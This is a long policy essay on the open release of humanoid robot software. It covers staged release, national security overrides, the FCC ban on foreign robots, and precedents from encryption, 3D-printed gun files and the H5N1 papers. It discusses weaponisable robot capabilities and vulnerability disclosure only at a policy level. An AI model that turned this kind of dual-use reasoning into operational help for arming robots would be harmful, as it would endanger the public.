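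The promise to review customers looks weaker. Kharon found that at least eight of the universities that bought Unitree products held licences for classified defence work. One of them, North University of China, stated in documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". A reseller may have handled the sale, in which case the review did not cover the buyer. Outsiders are unlikely to learn more, because Chinese rules from March 2025 restrict what anyone may publish about the military. Austin Wang, a RAND researcher, told Kharon that Unitree could not lawfully disclose such details even if it knew them.

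The Pentagon added Unitree to its list of Chinese military companies in June 2026, after publishing and quickly withdrawing an earlier version in February, as Kharon reported. The listing reflects the American government's view of the company's place in China's defence industry and is not a ruling on the pledge.

Unitree publicly promised not to weaponise its software, but its contract terms are narrower. Buyers of its robot dogs must agree to conditions that prohibit unauthorised modification and rule out use for terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and "any other military purposes that jeopardize national security and interests". A soldier could argue that arming a robot for his own country's army protects national security. The terms for Unitree's ROS packages are even looser, because their BSD licence contains no weapons ban and so lets anyone who downloads the packages weaponise them.

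A weapons clause is easy to write and may influence companies and universities that care about their reputations, but a laboratory should not lower its estimate of the risk from armies or armed groups because it has included one.

### Choosing a form for each item

Full release suits the walking controller, item (a), if tests show it performs about as well as existing public controllers. Delaying release would not help defenders, who would have no fix to install in the meantime, and outsiders need the files to test the controller. If the tests showed that it performs much better than public controllers, the laboratory could first publish the paper and the weights for its own robot. It would hold back the training code until an outside reviewer had examined the risk of other people using it to adapt the method to heavier machines.

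The laboratory should release the manipulation model, item (b), in two stages. It would first host the model so that other groups could test it with their own cameras and robots, while an auditor with full access fine-tuned it to find its worst uses. If neither the groups nor the auditor found a serious new ability, the laboratory would publish the weights on a date announced in advance. Skipping a stage in which only approved users can download the weights also avoids the export checks that come with such downloads.

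The laboratory can release the full dataset, item (c), once it has blurred faces, removed recordings that identify a home and obtained consent from the people who appear. Holding back part of the data would do little to stop a state programme and would make the manipulation model harder to check.

The coordination program, item (d), needs the most restraint. The laboratory could publish a paper with simulation results and run the program as a hosted service, because destinations change slowly enough for a remote server to send them. Google also chose to host ER 2, which *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presents as a model for coordinating robots. Hosting would let the laboratory limit the number of robots and refuse requests that look like drone flights. Reviewers could read the source code under an agreement. Publishing the source code of a version restricted to warehouse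 robots would be a poor substitute for these measures, because a programmer could delete the restriction. The service would need money and staff for years, so a laboratory without them should publish only the paper until it has compared the program with existing public software.

### Duties after release

The laboratory still has work to do after publication, starting with documentation. Users need to know what the item is for, which robots the laboratory tested it on and where it fails. Google DeepMind's sheet for On-Device 2, for example, says that the company tested the model mainly on standing two-armed robots and that the risks of moving robots fall outside its scope. Anyone who put the model on a walking humanoid would know that this use was untested.

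The laboratory should also sign its files. An attacker who replaces a file may also replace the fingerprint published next to it, but forging a digital signature requires the laboratory's private key. Signatures do not protect against someone who is authorized to publish releases. In the attempted XZ Utils backdoor, the attacker had gained a maintainer's trust and could issue official versions. A second person should therefore review every change before the laboratory signs it.

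People who find a flaw need a contact address and a promised response time. At a university, the student who wrote the code may leave within a year, so the address should belong to the laboratory. The laboratory should also list the outside software and services the release relies on. According to iTiger's *Unitree Technology Responds to Robot Security Vulnerabilities*, Unitree attributed one problem with its Go1 to hackers who obtained keys for another company's cloud service. If a flaw is dangerous, the laboratory can stop downloads and publish a safer version. The UK AI Security Institute notes that this can slow the spread of a model even though existing copies remain.

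Finally, the laboratory should keep a public record of misuse and serious accidents. It can search for altered copies by testing whether two models share an origin, although a determined user can defeat these tests. Public databases may supply further leads. One example is OECD's *China Showcases AI-Powered Humanoid Robots for Security and Policing* (2026), a database entry on humanoids designed for riot control and military use. The entry's summary is AI-generated, so the laboratory should check the original reports before adding a case. After each confirmed case, it should reconsider whether to release any remaining files.

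## When national security should override publication

A government, a funder or a laboratory's own university may object on national security grounds to a release that the law allows. In an override, the objection wins and the laboratory publishes less than it wanted to. The argument for an override has five premises:

1. The release could lead to grave harm.
2. This particular release would contribute materially to that harm.
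3. Withholding the material would prevent the harm or usefully delay it.
4. No narrower measure would do.
5. The gain in security would exceed the loss to science and safety.

All five conditions have to hold, because proving that a harm would be grave does not show that withholding one file would reduce it.

### Objections to the premises

A requirement of grave harm is a real test only if objectors to publication have to specify the harm, including who would do what, to whom and with which robots. Otherwise, they could block almost any robot program by imagining a catastrophe. Others can check a specific scenario against battery life, prices and failure rates, and many humanoid scenarios will fail. Asking for proof that the harm has already happened would be too strict, since the first proof might be an attack.

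People who dispute that a release would make a material contribution usually argue that someone else has already published the same thing. They are often right, but an earlier publication is a substitute only if the same people can use it for the same purpose.

Withholding may also fail because files leak and other groups find the same results. Two students matched GPT-2 before OpenAI released the full model. A delay of a few months can still help if defenders can use the time, for example to repair a flaw. Otherwise, it postpones the benefits along with the harm.

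A critic can always think of another narrow measure to try first, so the fourth premise could block every override. Only measures that are available and would work in time should count. For example, a licence clause against weapons use is not an alternative when the concern is an armed group that will ignore it. It is reasonable to ask the objector to list the measures considered and explain why each would fail.

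The balance of gains and losses is the hardest to judge, because an attack is easy to picture, while the people who miss out on scientific benefits never learn what they missed. Secrecy can also reduce security, because outsiders cannot inspect the code or weights for faults. Defenders of an override can reply that a laboratory can publish a withheld file later but cannot recall a published one. That is a good argument for a short hold while people gather evidence, but a much weaker one for a permanent hold, because the lost benefits add up every year while substitutes appear.

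A simple calculation shows why the search for narrower measures needs its own premise. Let H be the size of the harm, Δp the amount by which the release raises its probability, and d the share of that increase that withholding prevents. Then:

gain from withholding = H × Δp × d

Suppose, with invented numbers, that release raises the probability of a 1,000-unit harm by two percentage points, and that withholding prevents half of that increase. Withholding then reduces expected harm by 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 = 10 units. If science loses 5 units of benefit as a result, the net gain is 5, so withholding is better than full release. But suppose the laboratory could instead host the program on its own server, which would prevent 40% of the increase with a loss to science of only 1 unit. The net gain from hosting would be 8 − 1 = 7, so the override is not justified, although an official who compared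 it only with full release would have approved it.

### Protection from attack, military lead and industry

People use "national security" for at least three aims, and each would justify different limits on publication.

If a file would help an attacker, protection from attack justifies withholding it until a defence exists. The attacker's nationality hardly matters, because a domestic criminal can download the file as easily as a foreign agent.

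A government that wants to keep a military lead over a few rival armies can justify secrecy about a result that a rival lacks and could use, for roughly as long as the lead would last. NSDD-189, the Reagan-era directive on federally funded research, names classification as the tool for such secrecy. Keeping a military lead can also conflict with protection from attack. An army that hopes to exploit a flaw in a rival's robots has a reason to leave the flaw unrepaired, even if its own country's citizens have the same robots at home.

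Protecting sales and jobs is not reason enough to block publication. American companies may have lost business when Chinese firms copied the actuators from MIT's Mini Cheetah, but that is not the grave harm an override requires. Governments can protect their industries with tariffs, subsidies and purchasing rules instead. They can fairly reply that depending on a foreign supplier for robots could be dangerous in a war, but the remedy is to build more factories, and keeping a walking controller secret would not do that.

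An objector should therefore say which aim the restriction serves. Otherwise a company's wish to avoid competition can borrow the urgency of an attack.

### Encryption code in the 1990s

American export rules in the 1990s required a licence before anyone published encryption source code online. Officials feared that foreign governments and criminals would use it to hide messages from American intelligence. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, a ruling on printable guns, federal appeals judge Krause (2026) re-examined three older cases that lawyers often cite for the idea that code is speech. Two of them concerned the encryption rules.

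In the best-known case, Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish the code for an encryption algorithm he had written. A divided panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him in 1999. The majority found that cryptographers used source code to state ideas precisely, test them formally and let colleagues review them. The dissenting judge called the code a building tool whose ultimate purpose was to encrypt messages. The court then withdrew the opinion and agreed to rehear the case, but the rehearing became moot, so the ruling never became binding law.

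A second professor, Peter Junger, challenged the same rules because he wanted to post encryption code on his website. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit went further than the Bernstein panel and held that the First Amendment's protection of speech covers source code generally. It compared code to a musical score, which most people can't read but musicians use to communicate. It also told the lower court to apply intermediate scrutiny, under which a rule can stand if it serves an important public interest without restricting much more speech than necessary. The Sixth Circuit did not decide whether the encryption rules met that standard.

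The third case, from 2001, concerned a program that unlocked copy-protected DVDs. The Second Circuit accepted that programmers can communicate with each other through code, but upheld the ban on distributing this program because the ban targeted what the code could make a computer do.

The courts never settled whether the government could require a licence for encryption code, and the code spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann released his encryption program PGP free of charge in 1991, and people abroad were soon using it. In January 2000 the government dropped most of the licensing requirement for publicly available source code.

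The national security case for restricting the publication of encryption software was weak. Encryption could do grave harm by hiding messages from intelligence agencies, but capable foreigners could write their own programs from published mathematics, and the rules did not stop copies from crossing borders. Restriction also did considerable harm, because ordinary people and companies needed encryption to protect themselves. A walking controller has no comparable defensive use, so the encryption precedent supports publishing robot software mainly through the arguments that foreigners can write their own and that rules do not stop copies from spreading.

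### Printable gun files

Defense Distributed, a Texas company, publishes files for 3D-printing guns, including the Liberator, a single-shot plastic pistol with no serial number. By the time the State Department ordered the company to take its files down in May 2013, people had downloaded the Liberator files about 100,000 times. The company sued. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records, and the federal government settled in 2018.

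*Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026) recounts how the dispute continued after the settlement. In July of the settlement year, New Jersey's attorney general threatened to sue unless the company stopped publishing the files for the state's residents. The company removed them from its website, then mailed them to customers on USB drives and memory cards until November. That month, New Jersey made it a crime to give digital instructions that can program a 3D printer to make a gun or its parts to anyone in the state who is not a licensed or registered gun manufacturer. The company put its files back online in 2020. It now screens its customers and refuses New Jersey residents who lack a federal firearms licence and anyone outside the United States.

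On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit, which covers New Jersey, unanimously upheld the dismissal of the company's lawsuit. Krause wrote that the First Amendment can cover code, but does not cover purely functional code with no expressive purpose or use. To tell the difference, a court has to look at:

- the kind of code, such as source code or object code
- how people use it
- who is communicating with whom
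- what the code is for
- what, if anything, it communicates

The company had described its files too vaguely for the judges to apply this test, and had declined a chance to add detail. The court therefore did not decide whether gun files are speech, or whether the New Jersey law would survive if they were. Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) argued that the ruling improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code, if they can show that it is expressive.

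The Third Circuit refused a rehearing on 10 April, so the ruling stands unless the Supreme Court takes the case, according to Jersey Vindicator. Defense Distributed (2026) petitioned the Court on 10 August, arguing that appeals courts now disagree and asking whether communicative code is covered automatically or only with further signs of expressiveness.

Under the Third Circuit's test, a robotics laboratory could probably defend source code more easily than weights, which nobody can read. It could argue that researchers exchange weights to check each other's results, but it would need evidence of that use. Even if the laboratory won on this point, the government would only have to justify its restriction.

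The gun files meet the premise of material contribution better than encryption did, because a ready-to-print file replaces much of a gunsmith's skill. Withholding them in 2018 could do little about copies people had held since 2013. The New Jersey law is a better model than a general takedown order, since it names a function and a group of recipients and does not restrict other publications. Partly for this reason, the court rejected the company's complaint that the law was too vague.

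A law similar to one restricting files for 3D-printed guns would be hard to write for most robot software. A gun file has an obvious product, but a ban on code that "may be used" to arm a robot could cover every walking controller, because armed robots use walking controllers too.

### The American ban on new foreign-made robots

Governments can also restrict machines without restricting knowledge. On 28 July 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) added foreign-produced advanced robotic devices to its Covered List of equipment that poses an unacceptable security risk. Most electronic devices need the FCC's authorisation before anyone can import, market or sell them in the United States, and listed equipment cannot get it. A group of government agencies convened by the White House had sent the FCC a determination the day before, and the FCC (2026) concluded that the law required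 it to comply.

According to the law firm Wiley's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Power Inverters and Advanced Robotic Devices* (2026), a robot is covered if it moves on the ground, operates at a distance from a human operator and weighs more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg), including any docking station. It must also have a sensor, a network connection of at least 200 kilobits a second, and software that controls functions such as navigation or data collection. The definition of software includes model weights. Humanoids, robot dogs, delivery robots and many household robots fit this description. Drones have their own entry on the list, while medical devices, road vehicles and fixed industrial arms are excluded.

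Whether a robot counts as "foreign-produced" depends on where it is built and how much of its component cost is American, regardless of the maker's nationality. According to Sidley's *FCC Adds All Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026), a robot avoids the ban if it is built in the United States and American components make up more than 65% of the total cost of components. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029. If an Ohio company assembles a humanoid from $20,000 of components, including $8,000 of Chinese motors and German gears, only 60% of the cost is American, so the robot counts as foreign. The Chinese law firm Han Kun's *准入式贸易管控* (2026) notes that the purchasing rule behind this test waives the cost requirement for ordinary off-the-shelf products, and that the FCC has not explained whether the waiver applies here.

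The agencies gave two reasons for the ban. Dependence on foreign robots could disrupt the American economy and national security, and connected robots could let outsiders collect data on Americans or take control of the robots. K&L Gates' *FCC Adds Foreign Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List* (2026) describes some of the evidence, including an incident in which someone remotely accessed thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000.

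The ban has broad exceptions. Owners may keep their robots, and shops may still import and sell models that the FCC had already authorised. According to the FCC fact sheet, the ban does not affect purchases by the federal government. The Department of War can also approve particular models if the maker applies by 1 January 2028 and submits a plan to manufacture in the United States.

These exceptions make more sense for building an industry than for preventing attacks. A robot that secretly sends out video is just as dangerous if the FCC authorised it in June, and more dangerous in a government office than in a warehouse, although separate purchasing rules may cover some of that gap. Applicants for approval must state how many people they will hire, how much factory space they will add and how much they will invest. Sidley describes the process as industrial policy. In *Experts react to FCC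 limits on U.S. imports* (Demaitre, 2026), Evan Beard, whose company Standard Bots makes robots in New York, welcomed the ban as protection from subsidised foreign competitors. Robert Little, a robotics adviser quoted in the same article, considered cybersecurity the most important reason for the ban and cited the backdoor in Unitree's robots.

Beijing quickly accused the United States of protectionism, according to AP's *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026). The ban covers robots from every foreign country, but Chinese companies have the most to lose. ABC News' *US bans foreign-made humanoid robots, targeting China over national security* (2026) reports that Unitree and AGIBOT each shipped more than 5,000 of the roughly 15,000 humanoids sold worldwide in 2025, while Tesla and Figure AI each shipped a few hundred or fewer. In the same report,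 a Morningstar analyst said the ban would not materially slow China's development of humanoids, because the country has a large domestic manufacturing base and can export elsewhere.

### How the ban affects researchers

American software developers rely heavily on Chinese robots, as Caixin's *U.S. Takes Aim at Chinese Robot-Makers With Sweeping Import Ban* (2026) notes. NVIDIA's reference humanoid uses a Unitree body. Georg Stieler, a robotics consultant, told Demaitre that the ban could cut researchers and start-ups off from future low-cost Chinese robots before comparable Western ones exist. He pointed to drones, where years of restrictions on China's DJI have not produced a competitive American maker for the mass consumer market.

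The immediate damage is smaller. A laboratory can keep using its robots and buy more of any model that the FCC has already authorised. It can also import motors and batteries separately, because the list does not cover robot components. FCC rules let organisations import some unauthorised devices for research and development, currently up to 4,000 units, but the agency has proposed cutting that limit to 40 for equipment on the list. Forty would be enough for most universities, though perhaps not for a company that collects training data with a large fleet.

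Over several years, the ban could make software for Chinese robots harder to test, although it does not stop anyone from publishing it. If Chinese laboratories move to new models that Americans cannot buy, researchers in the two countries will find it harder to reproduce each other's results.

### Machines or software as the point of control

Whether it is better to control software or hardware depends on the danger. An attacker who already has an ordinary robot may need only a file to misuse it. Customs officers can count and stop machines, but files cross borders in seconds. Hardware controls work best when the harmful machine is expensive and hard to replace, as a large weatherproof humanoid would be. They work poorly against small drones and against robots that people can build from ordinary parts.

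They can also fail because of false paperwork. On 21 July 2026 the FCC moved to revoke its authorisation of equipment from Odyssey Robot, a company that had described its drone as American-made. According to Han Kun, the supposed assembler in Texas denied doing any business with the company, and the test reports showed that the testing was done in China.

Rules about objects also raise questions of definition. In August 2026 a federal judge in Texas permanently barred the government from enforcing parts of its rule on unfinished gun parts against Defense Distributed, according to TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic* (2026). Stempel's *US appeals court throws out California, Giffords ‘ghost guns’ challenge* (2026) reports that on 21 August the Ninth Circuit rejected a challenge by California and a gun control group, which had called the same rule too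 weak but had not shown that its treatment of unfinished rifle parts harmed them.

The risk of spying and remote takeover depends more on a robot's software and who can update it than on where the robot was built. The FCC's definition mentions weights, but whether a robot is banned depends on where it was built and what it was built from. An American-built humanoid with unsafe foreign software would pass, while a German robot running audited American software would need special approval. The Commerce Department's rule on connected cars addresses this danger more directly. It targets links to China or Russia, and applies to software from model year 2027 and to hardware from 2030.

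China takes almost the opposite approach. Announcement No. 63 exempts most finished humanoids but requires licences for software and know-how designed for them. This may protect a technological lead, but it does little to stop foreign armies from buying capable humanoids.

Restricting publication is a poor way to control general robot software, because it affects thousands of honest users and the material is available from many sources. It makes more sense when a file has one narrow, harmful function. For most humanoid releases, controls on weapons, explosives and specialised military robots would address the danger more directly and leave researchers free to publish.

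### The premises applied to six items

None of the four items from the invented laboratory clearly justifies an override at present.

| Item | Premise most in doubt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Walking controller | Material contribution, because G1 owners already have walking software | No override unless tests show a large improvement |
| (b) Manipulation model | Material contribution, and hosting with an audit is a narrower measure | No override |
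| (c) Dataset | Useful delay, because a state can record its own data | No override, though privacy may justify cuts |
| (d) Coordination program | Material contribution, until someone compares it with public software | Short hold on the source code at most |
| Model trained to handle weapons | Useful delay, because general models are quick to learn new tasks | Override for weights, recordings and detailed training instructions |
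| Unrepaired flaw in robots in use | Useful delay, if the manufacturer does nothing | Override for the attack method until a deadline |

Suppose another laboratory has trained a humanoid to pick up, aim and reload a rifle. The harm is clear and lethal. There is less reason to think a release would help a state, because a humanoid with a rifle is a poor weapon compared with a drone, and an army could make its own recordings. But a small group would gain a skill that ordinary manipulation models lack.

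The protection may not last. In NVIDIA's tests, GR00T 2 learned new tasks from five demonstrations, so a group with a rifle and a suitable robot might soon teach a general model the same skill. But even a modest security gain justifies the override here, because the skill has few civilian uses. Bomb-disposal teams that need to unload weapons could get access individually. The laboratory could still publish what it learned about grasping in general, and even a paper warning that the training had worked.

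The second hard example is a flaw that lets a stranger take control of robots already in people's homes. Publishing a working attack would immediately let every reader do this, and a moving robot can injure someone. A delay would give the manufacturer time to write a repair and owners time to install it. A complete ban on discussing the flaw would go too far, because owners who know of the danger can protect themselves by disconnecting their robots. The researcher should tell the manufacturer everything, warn owners in general terms and hold back only the details of the attack.

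Keeping a flaw secret becomes less useful over time, because others may discover it. If attackers find it at a constant rate of 0.95 a year, the illustrative baseline from Commey's model of substitutes, the probability that they have found it after t years is 1 − exp(−0.95t), or 21% after 90 days and 61% after a year. A 90-day deadline therefore preserves most of the value of secrecy while putting pressure on a slow manufacturer. Without a deadline, a company that ignores reports, as Mayoral-Vilches accused Unitree of doing, could leave its customers at risk indefinitely.

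The American import ban nearly made this problem worse. FCC rules forbid changes to listed equipment, so robots authorised before the ban could not have received even a minor security patch. The same day, the agency issued a waiver until at least 1 January 2029 for software updates that protect consumers. Sidley notes that the waiver does not cover hardware changes. If a circuit board had a flaw, the manufacturer would need separate permission to sell a corrected version.

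### Conditions for an override

Any body that overrides publication should write down the harm, the aim and the evidence, so that others can check the premises. The scope of the override should match the harm. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic failed on this point because it cited military intelligence users in a few countries but shut out nearly all foreigners.

An override also needs an end date. The robot ban has a deadline for manufacturers to apply for exemptions but no expiry date, so it stays in force until somebody acts to remove it. A hold on publication should instead lapse unless the objector renews it with current evidence. Substitutes appear quickly in robotics, so a restriction that made sense when it was imposed may protect nothing six months later.

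Reviewing restrictions early is practical. The FCC listed power inverters, which convert electric current, on the same day as robots. Just over three weeks later, on 20 August, it revised the inverter entry after a second security determination, narrowing it in some respects, according to Cooley (2026). People subject to a restriction should also be able to request a review. Applicants for an exemption from the robot ban cannot appeal, because the Department of War's decisions are final.

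An order that met these conditions for the coordination program, item (d), might look like this:

| Condition | What the order could state |
|---|---|
| Named harm and aim | One person could direct ten armed drones at a power station; the aim is protection from attack |
| Evidence of added risk | In a simulated comparison, the program controls more drones than the best public software |
| Narrow scope | The order covers only the source code; the paper, the simulation results and the hosted service stay available |
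| Narrower measures considered | A version restricted to warehouse robots would fail, because a programmer could delete the restriction |
| Use of the delay | Teams that protect power stations test their detection and jamming equipment against the program |
| Expiry | The order lapses after six months unless new evidence supports renewal |
| Review | The laboratory can challenge the reasons, and the release of equivalent public software triggers an immediate review |

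If the comparison showed that public software already did the same job, the order's second premise would be false, and the laboratory could publish the code.

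## Who should decide

Somebody has to judge whether national security justifies overriding open release of a particular file, and every candidate has a weakness. A laboratory understands its own software but wants to publish it. An intelligence agency may know which armed groups are looking for such software, but not how well it works. The table compares nine possible deciders, and its speeds are rough estimates.

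| Decider | What it knows | What it gains or loses | Whom it can bind | Speed | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authors | What the files can do | Careers that depend on publication | Themselves | Immediate | To the university or firm |
| Universities and firms | The research, contracts and export law | Reputation, grants or sales | Staff and students | Days to weeks | Mostly internal |
| Funders | Project plans before work starts | Results, and political support | Grant holders | Months | Depends on the grant |
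| Journals and conferences | Expert reviewers' opinions | Striking papers, and trust | Authors who want to appear there | Weeks to months | To an editor or chair |
| Preprint servers and code repositories | A little about very many files | Users, and freedom from blame | Users of that site | Hours to days | To the site's own staff |
| Professional societies | The state of the field | The field's reputation | Members, loosely | Months to years | Few formal routes |
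| Governments | Secret intelligence | Security, industry and votes | People under their jurisdiction | Hours for an order, years for a policy | Courts, if the law allows |
| Courts | The evidence both sides present | Little | The parties | Days for an emergency order, years for a final ruling | Higher courts |
| International bodies | Many countries' views | Agreement among members | Usually nobody directly | Months to years | Rarely any |

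Fast decisions tend to be hard to appeal. The Commerce Department's June order against Anthropic took effect at once, and Just Security noted at the time that the government had not published the order, the reason for it or its legal basis. Defense Distributed has had far more opportunity to argue its case, but its dispute over gun files has lasted 13 years. A six-month order against a robot program would probably expire before a court gave a final ruling, so the laboratory would also need a quicker review inside the agency.

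The possible decision-makers also control different things. According to Commey, laboratories choose the form of release, companies that host models can check identities and limit use, and regulators can require evaluations or change who is liable for harm. Several of them may therefore need to make decisions about the same file.

### Private gain and public harm

A laboratory that decides alone will weigh its own gains and losses, which differ from everyone else's. Commey writes a private laboratory's payoff from a form of release as

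U = π − χJ

where π is the laboratory's profit, J is the total harm over time, with later harm counting for less, and χ is the share of that harm that the laboratory bears.

A university seeks recognition and grants more than profit, but the same reasoning applies. Suppose, with invented numbers, that publishing the source code of the coordination program, item (d), would bring the laboratory 3 units of benefit and cause 20 units of harm, and that the laboratory would bear 5% of that harm. Its net benefit is 3 − 0.05 × 20 = 2, so it publishes. If the benefits to everyone, including the laboratory, total 12 units, society has a net loss of 20 − 12 = 8. The laboratory would withhold the code only if it bore more than 15% of the harm.

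Private incentives can also produce too much secrecy. Commey points out that restricted access protects a company's subscription revenue, its users' dependence on it and its access to the data they generate, whether or not it improves security. Suppose a company can earn 10 units by hosting a model, which causes 1 unit of harm, or 2 units by releasing the weights, which causes 4. The company will choose hosting because it earns more. But if the total benefit to society is 12 units from hosting and 25 from release, then after subtracting the harm, society gains 11 units from hosting and 21 from release.

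Making the company pay for all the harm would not correct this. Hosting would then be worth 9 units to the company, and release would be worth −2. Liability discourages reckless publication, but it gives a company no reason to publish when the benefits go to other people. Outside reviewers should therefore question a refusal to publish as closely as a release.

### The H5N1 papers of 2011 and 2012

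Biologists have more experience of outside review than roboticists, and their best-known case concerned H5N1 bird flu. Epstein (2025) reports in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the virus did not spread between humans, but over 50% of the few people who had caught it died. Two groups then produced mutated versions that spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for humans in flu research. Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his results to *Science*, and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted his to *Nature*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both studies.

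Concerns about misuse came up only in September 2011, when Fouchier presented his results at a scientific meeting. An earlier expert panel had looked closely at laboratory safety, but one member, the virologist Robert Webster, recalled that dual-use concerns "didn't really surface", according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, then reviewed both manuscripts. Epstein writes that government officials requested the review, while *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics* attributes the request to the journals' editors. In December the board unanimously recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the experiments to do harm. The health department agreed and sent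 this advice to the authors and editors. The advice was not binding. CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* reports that people involved called it a first.

The journals accepted redaction in principle, but only if the government created a way to share the missing details with people who needed them, according to Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published*. The board wanted this too. *Principals, Agents, and the Intersection between Scientists and Policy-Makers* recounts that its chair said the board did not mean to withhold the information from people with a legitimate need to know. But no such channel existed, and the board was still calling for one the following March.

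Meanwhile, the two lead researchers and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to pause this kind of experiment for 60 days, and later extended the pause to a year. In February the World Health Organization held a meeting where the authors explained their work further. The organization then advised publishing both papers in full, as Scientific American's *Biosecurity Board Recommends Publication of Mutant-Flu Studies* notes.

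The NSABB met again on 29 and 30 March to read revised manuscripts, question the authors and hear a classified briefing. It voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's paper in full. It also voted 12 to 6 to publish the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) reports that the majority thought the mutations did not seem to produce a virus that was both highly dangerous and able to spread through the air. They also thought the results could help health officials watch for threatening strains, and feared that redaction would damage international cooperation on flu.

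The six dissenters read the same manuscript and concluded that Fouchier's virus did spread through the air and appeared as dangerous as the original strain. They also doubted that existing surveillance systems could use the information soon. The two sides therefore disagreed about a scientific fact as well as how much risk to accept.

Both papers appeared in 2012. According to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*, neither needed redactions in the end, and Fouchier confirmed that his would include the mutant strain's full genetic sequence. He also needed the Dutch export licence. Some of the evidence that changed the board's mind stayed confidential, so outsiders could not judge whether the majority or the dissenters had the better case.

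### The rules that followed

In 2007, the NSABB proposed a general system for overseeing such research. *Why has Not There been More Research of Concern?* reports that the proposal had still received no official response when the controversy began more than four years later. The government then issued a policy in March 2012 telling agencies to scrutinise proposals that involved any of 15 dangerous pathogens or toxins and could produce any of seven effects, such as easier spread.

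A 2013 framework set stricter conditions for H5N1 research. Among other things, the virus had to be one that could evolve naturally, there had to be no safer method, and the researchers had to expect to share their results widely. Epstein considers the first condition the most important, because research on a virus that would never exist outside a laboratory creates a danger without preparing anyone for a likely outbreak. Officials above the funding agency carried out the review, to limit the agency's conflict of interest.

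Safety lapses at government laboratories led to a pause in funding for some flu and coronavirus experiments in October 2014. One group of scientists wanted a quantitative assessment of risks and benefits before anyone created more potential pandemic viruses. Another, which included Fouchier and Kawaoka, replied that such assessments are hard to make because research often has unexpected results. New rules followed in 2017 and 2024.

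The current policy is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), issued on 20 July. It bans federal funding for research that makes a biological agent more dangerous in any of seven ways and could seriously harm society. If a project only might have such a result, it can still get federal money after a review:

1. The lead researcher states in writing whether the project could have a dangerous result.
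2. The researcher and a committee of at least five experts at the institution assess the risks and benefits and write a plan to prevent the dangerous result.
3. A single government review body makes a recommendation, if practicable within 90 days.
4. The funding agency decides.

The review body can also check up to a quarter of the statements in which researchers reported no danger. An institution that breaks the rules may lose its grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences funding for up to five years. The policy does not set out an appeals process.

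The policy does much less to control publication. It suggests that journals consider their own review procedures and directs institutions to avoid releasing information that compromises national security. It does not prohibit purely computational work, including models and software, unless a foreign entity of concern takes part. The funding ban does not cover privately funded research, although institutions with federal life sciences funding must report such work.

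Microbiologists have criticised the policy's breadth. The American Society for Microbiology warned that stopping some of the research would weaken the response to future outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some people who want tighter rules fear the vague wording will cause confusion. The older policies named particular pathogens, which researchers could look up.

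### What robotics can borrow from biology

The H5N1 case strongly supports early review. By the time the NSABB saw the manuscripts, Fouchier had already described his results in public, and the board could recommend only publication, redaction or secrecy. If reviewers had seen the robot coordination program at the proposal stage, they could have asked the laboratory to plan and budget for a hosted version.

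Anyone who wants to restrict part of a release should first set up access for legitimate users. For item (d), the reviewers' agreement and the hosted service should be ready before the laboratory announces that it is withholding the source code.

Other parts of the system for overseeing biological research do not suit robotics. Governments have a reason to control experiments on viruses because a modified virus can escape and start a pandemic before anyone publishes the work. A program on a laboratory's computer harms nobody until someone runs it on a robot, so reviewers in robotics can usually let the research continue and concentrate on its release.

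Redacting a paper also does less to prevent misuse in robotics than in virology. A virologist with a complete paper still needs materials, skill and a suitable laboratory, whereas a drone operator with a working program may need only an afternoon to install it, even if the accompanying paper has been redacted. Journals are a weaker checkpoint in robotics too, because laboratories often post code before an editor sees anything.

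### Preprint screening and the proposals for robotics

Righetti and Boulanin report that bioRxiv and medRxiv, which host biology and health papers before peer review, screen submissions for material that poses a biosecurity or health risk. They found no equivalent screening of robotics papers on arXiv, and no incentive for roboticists to assess a program's risks before uploading it to GitHub. Screening robotics papers could catch instructions for arming a robot, but it would miss most dangerous software unless the screeners also checked the linked repositories. A rejected author could still post the paper on a personal website.

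Righetti and Boulanin propose a wider set of changes, starting with education. They want core robotics courses to cover dual-use risk and cybersecurity, because students may see a separate ethics class as unrelated to engineering. Teachers would need training first. Universities could begin without a national agreement, but better-informed authors would still have the same career reasons to publish.

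They also want to reward risk assessment. Funders could require an assessment with each proposal, and journals could accept a serious one as a research contribution in its own right. Prizes would be the easiest reward to introduce. Compulsory assessments would reach more people, but authors might copy the same paragraph between papers unless someone reviewed it properly.

Their most ambitious proposal is for organisations such as the IEEE Robotics and Automation Society and euRobotics to define risk categories, similar to the biosafety levels used in biology. Each category would have its own rules on screening and access. The table gives examples based on items discussed earlier.

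| Category | Rule | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| Low | No screening or access control | A walking controller no better than public ones |
| Medium | Some requirements | The manipulation model, item (b) |
| High | Extra measures to reduce the risk | The coordination program's source code |
| Unacceptable | No access to mainstream venues | A model trained to aim and reload a rifle |

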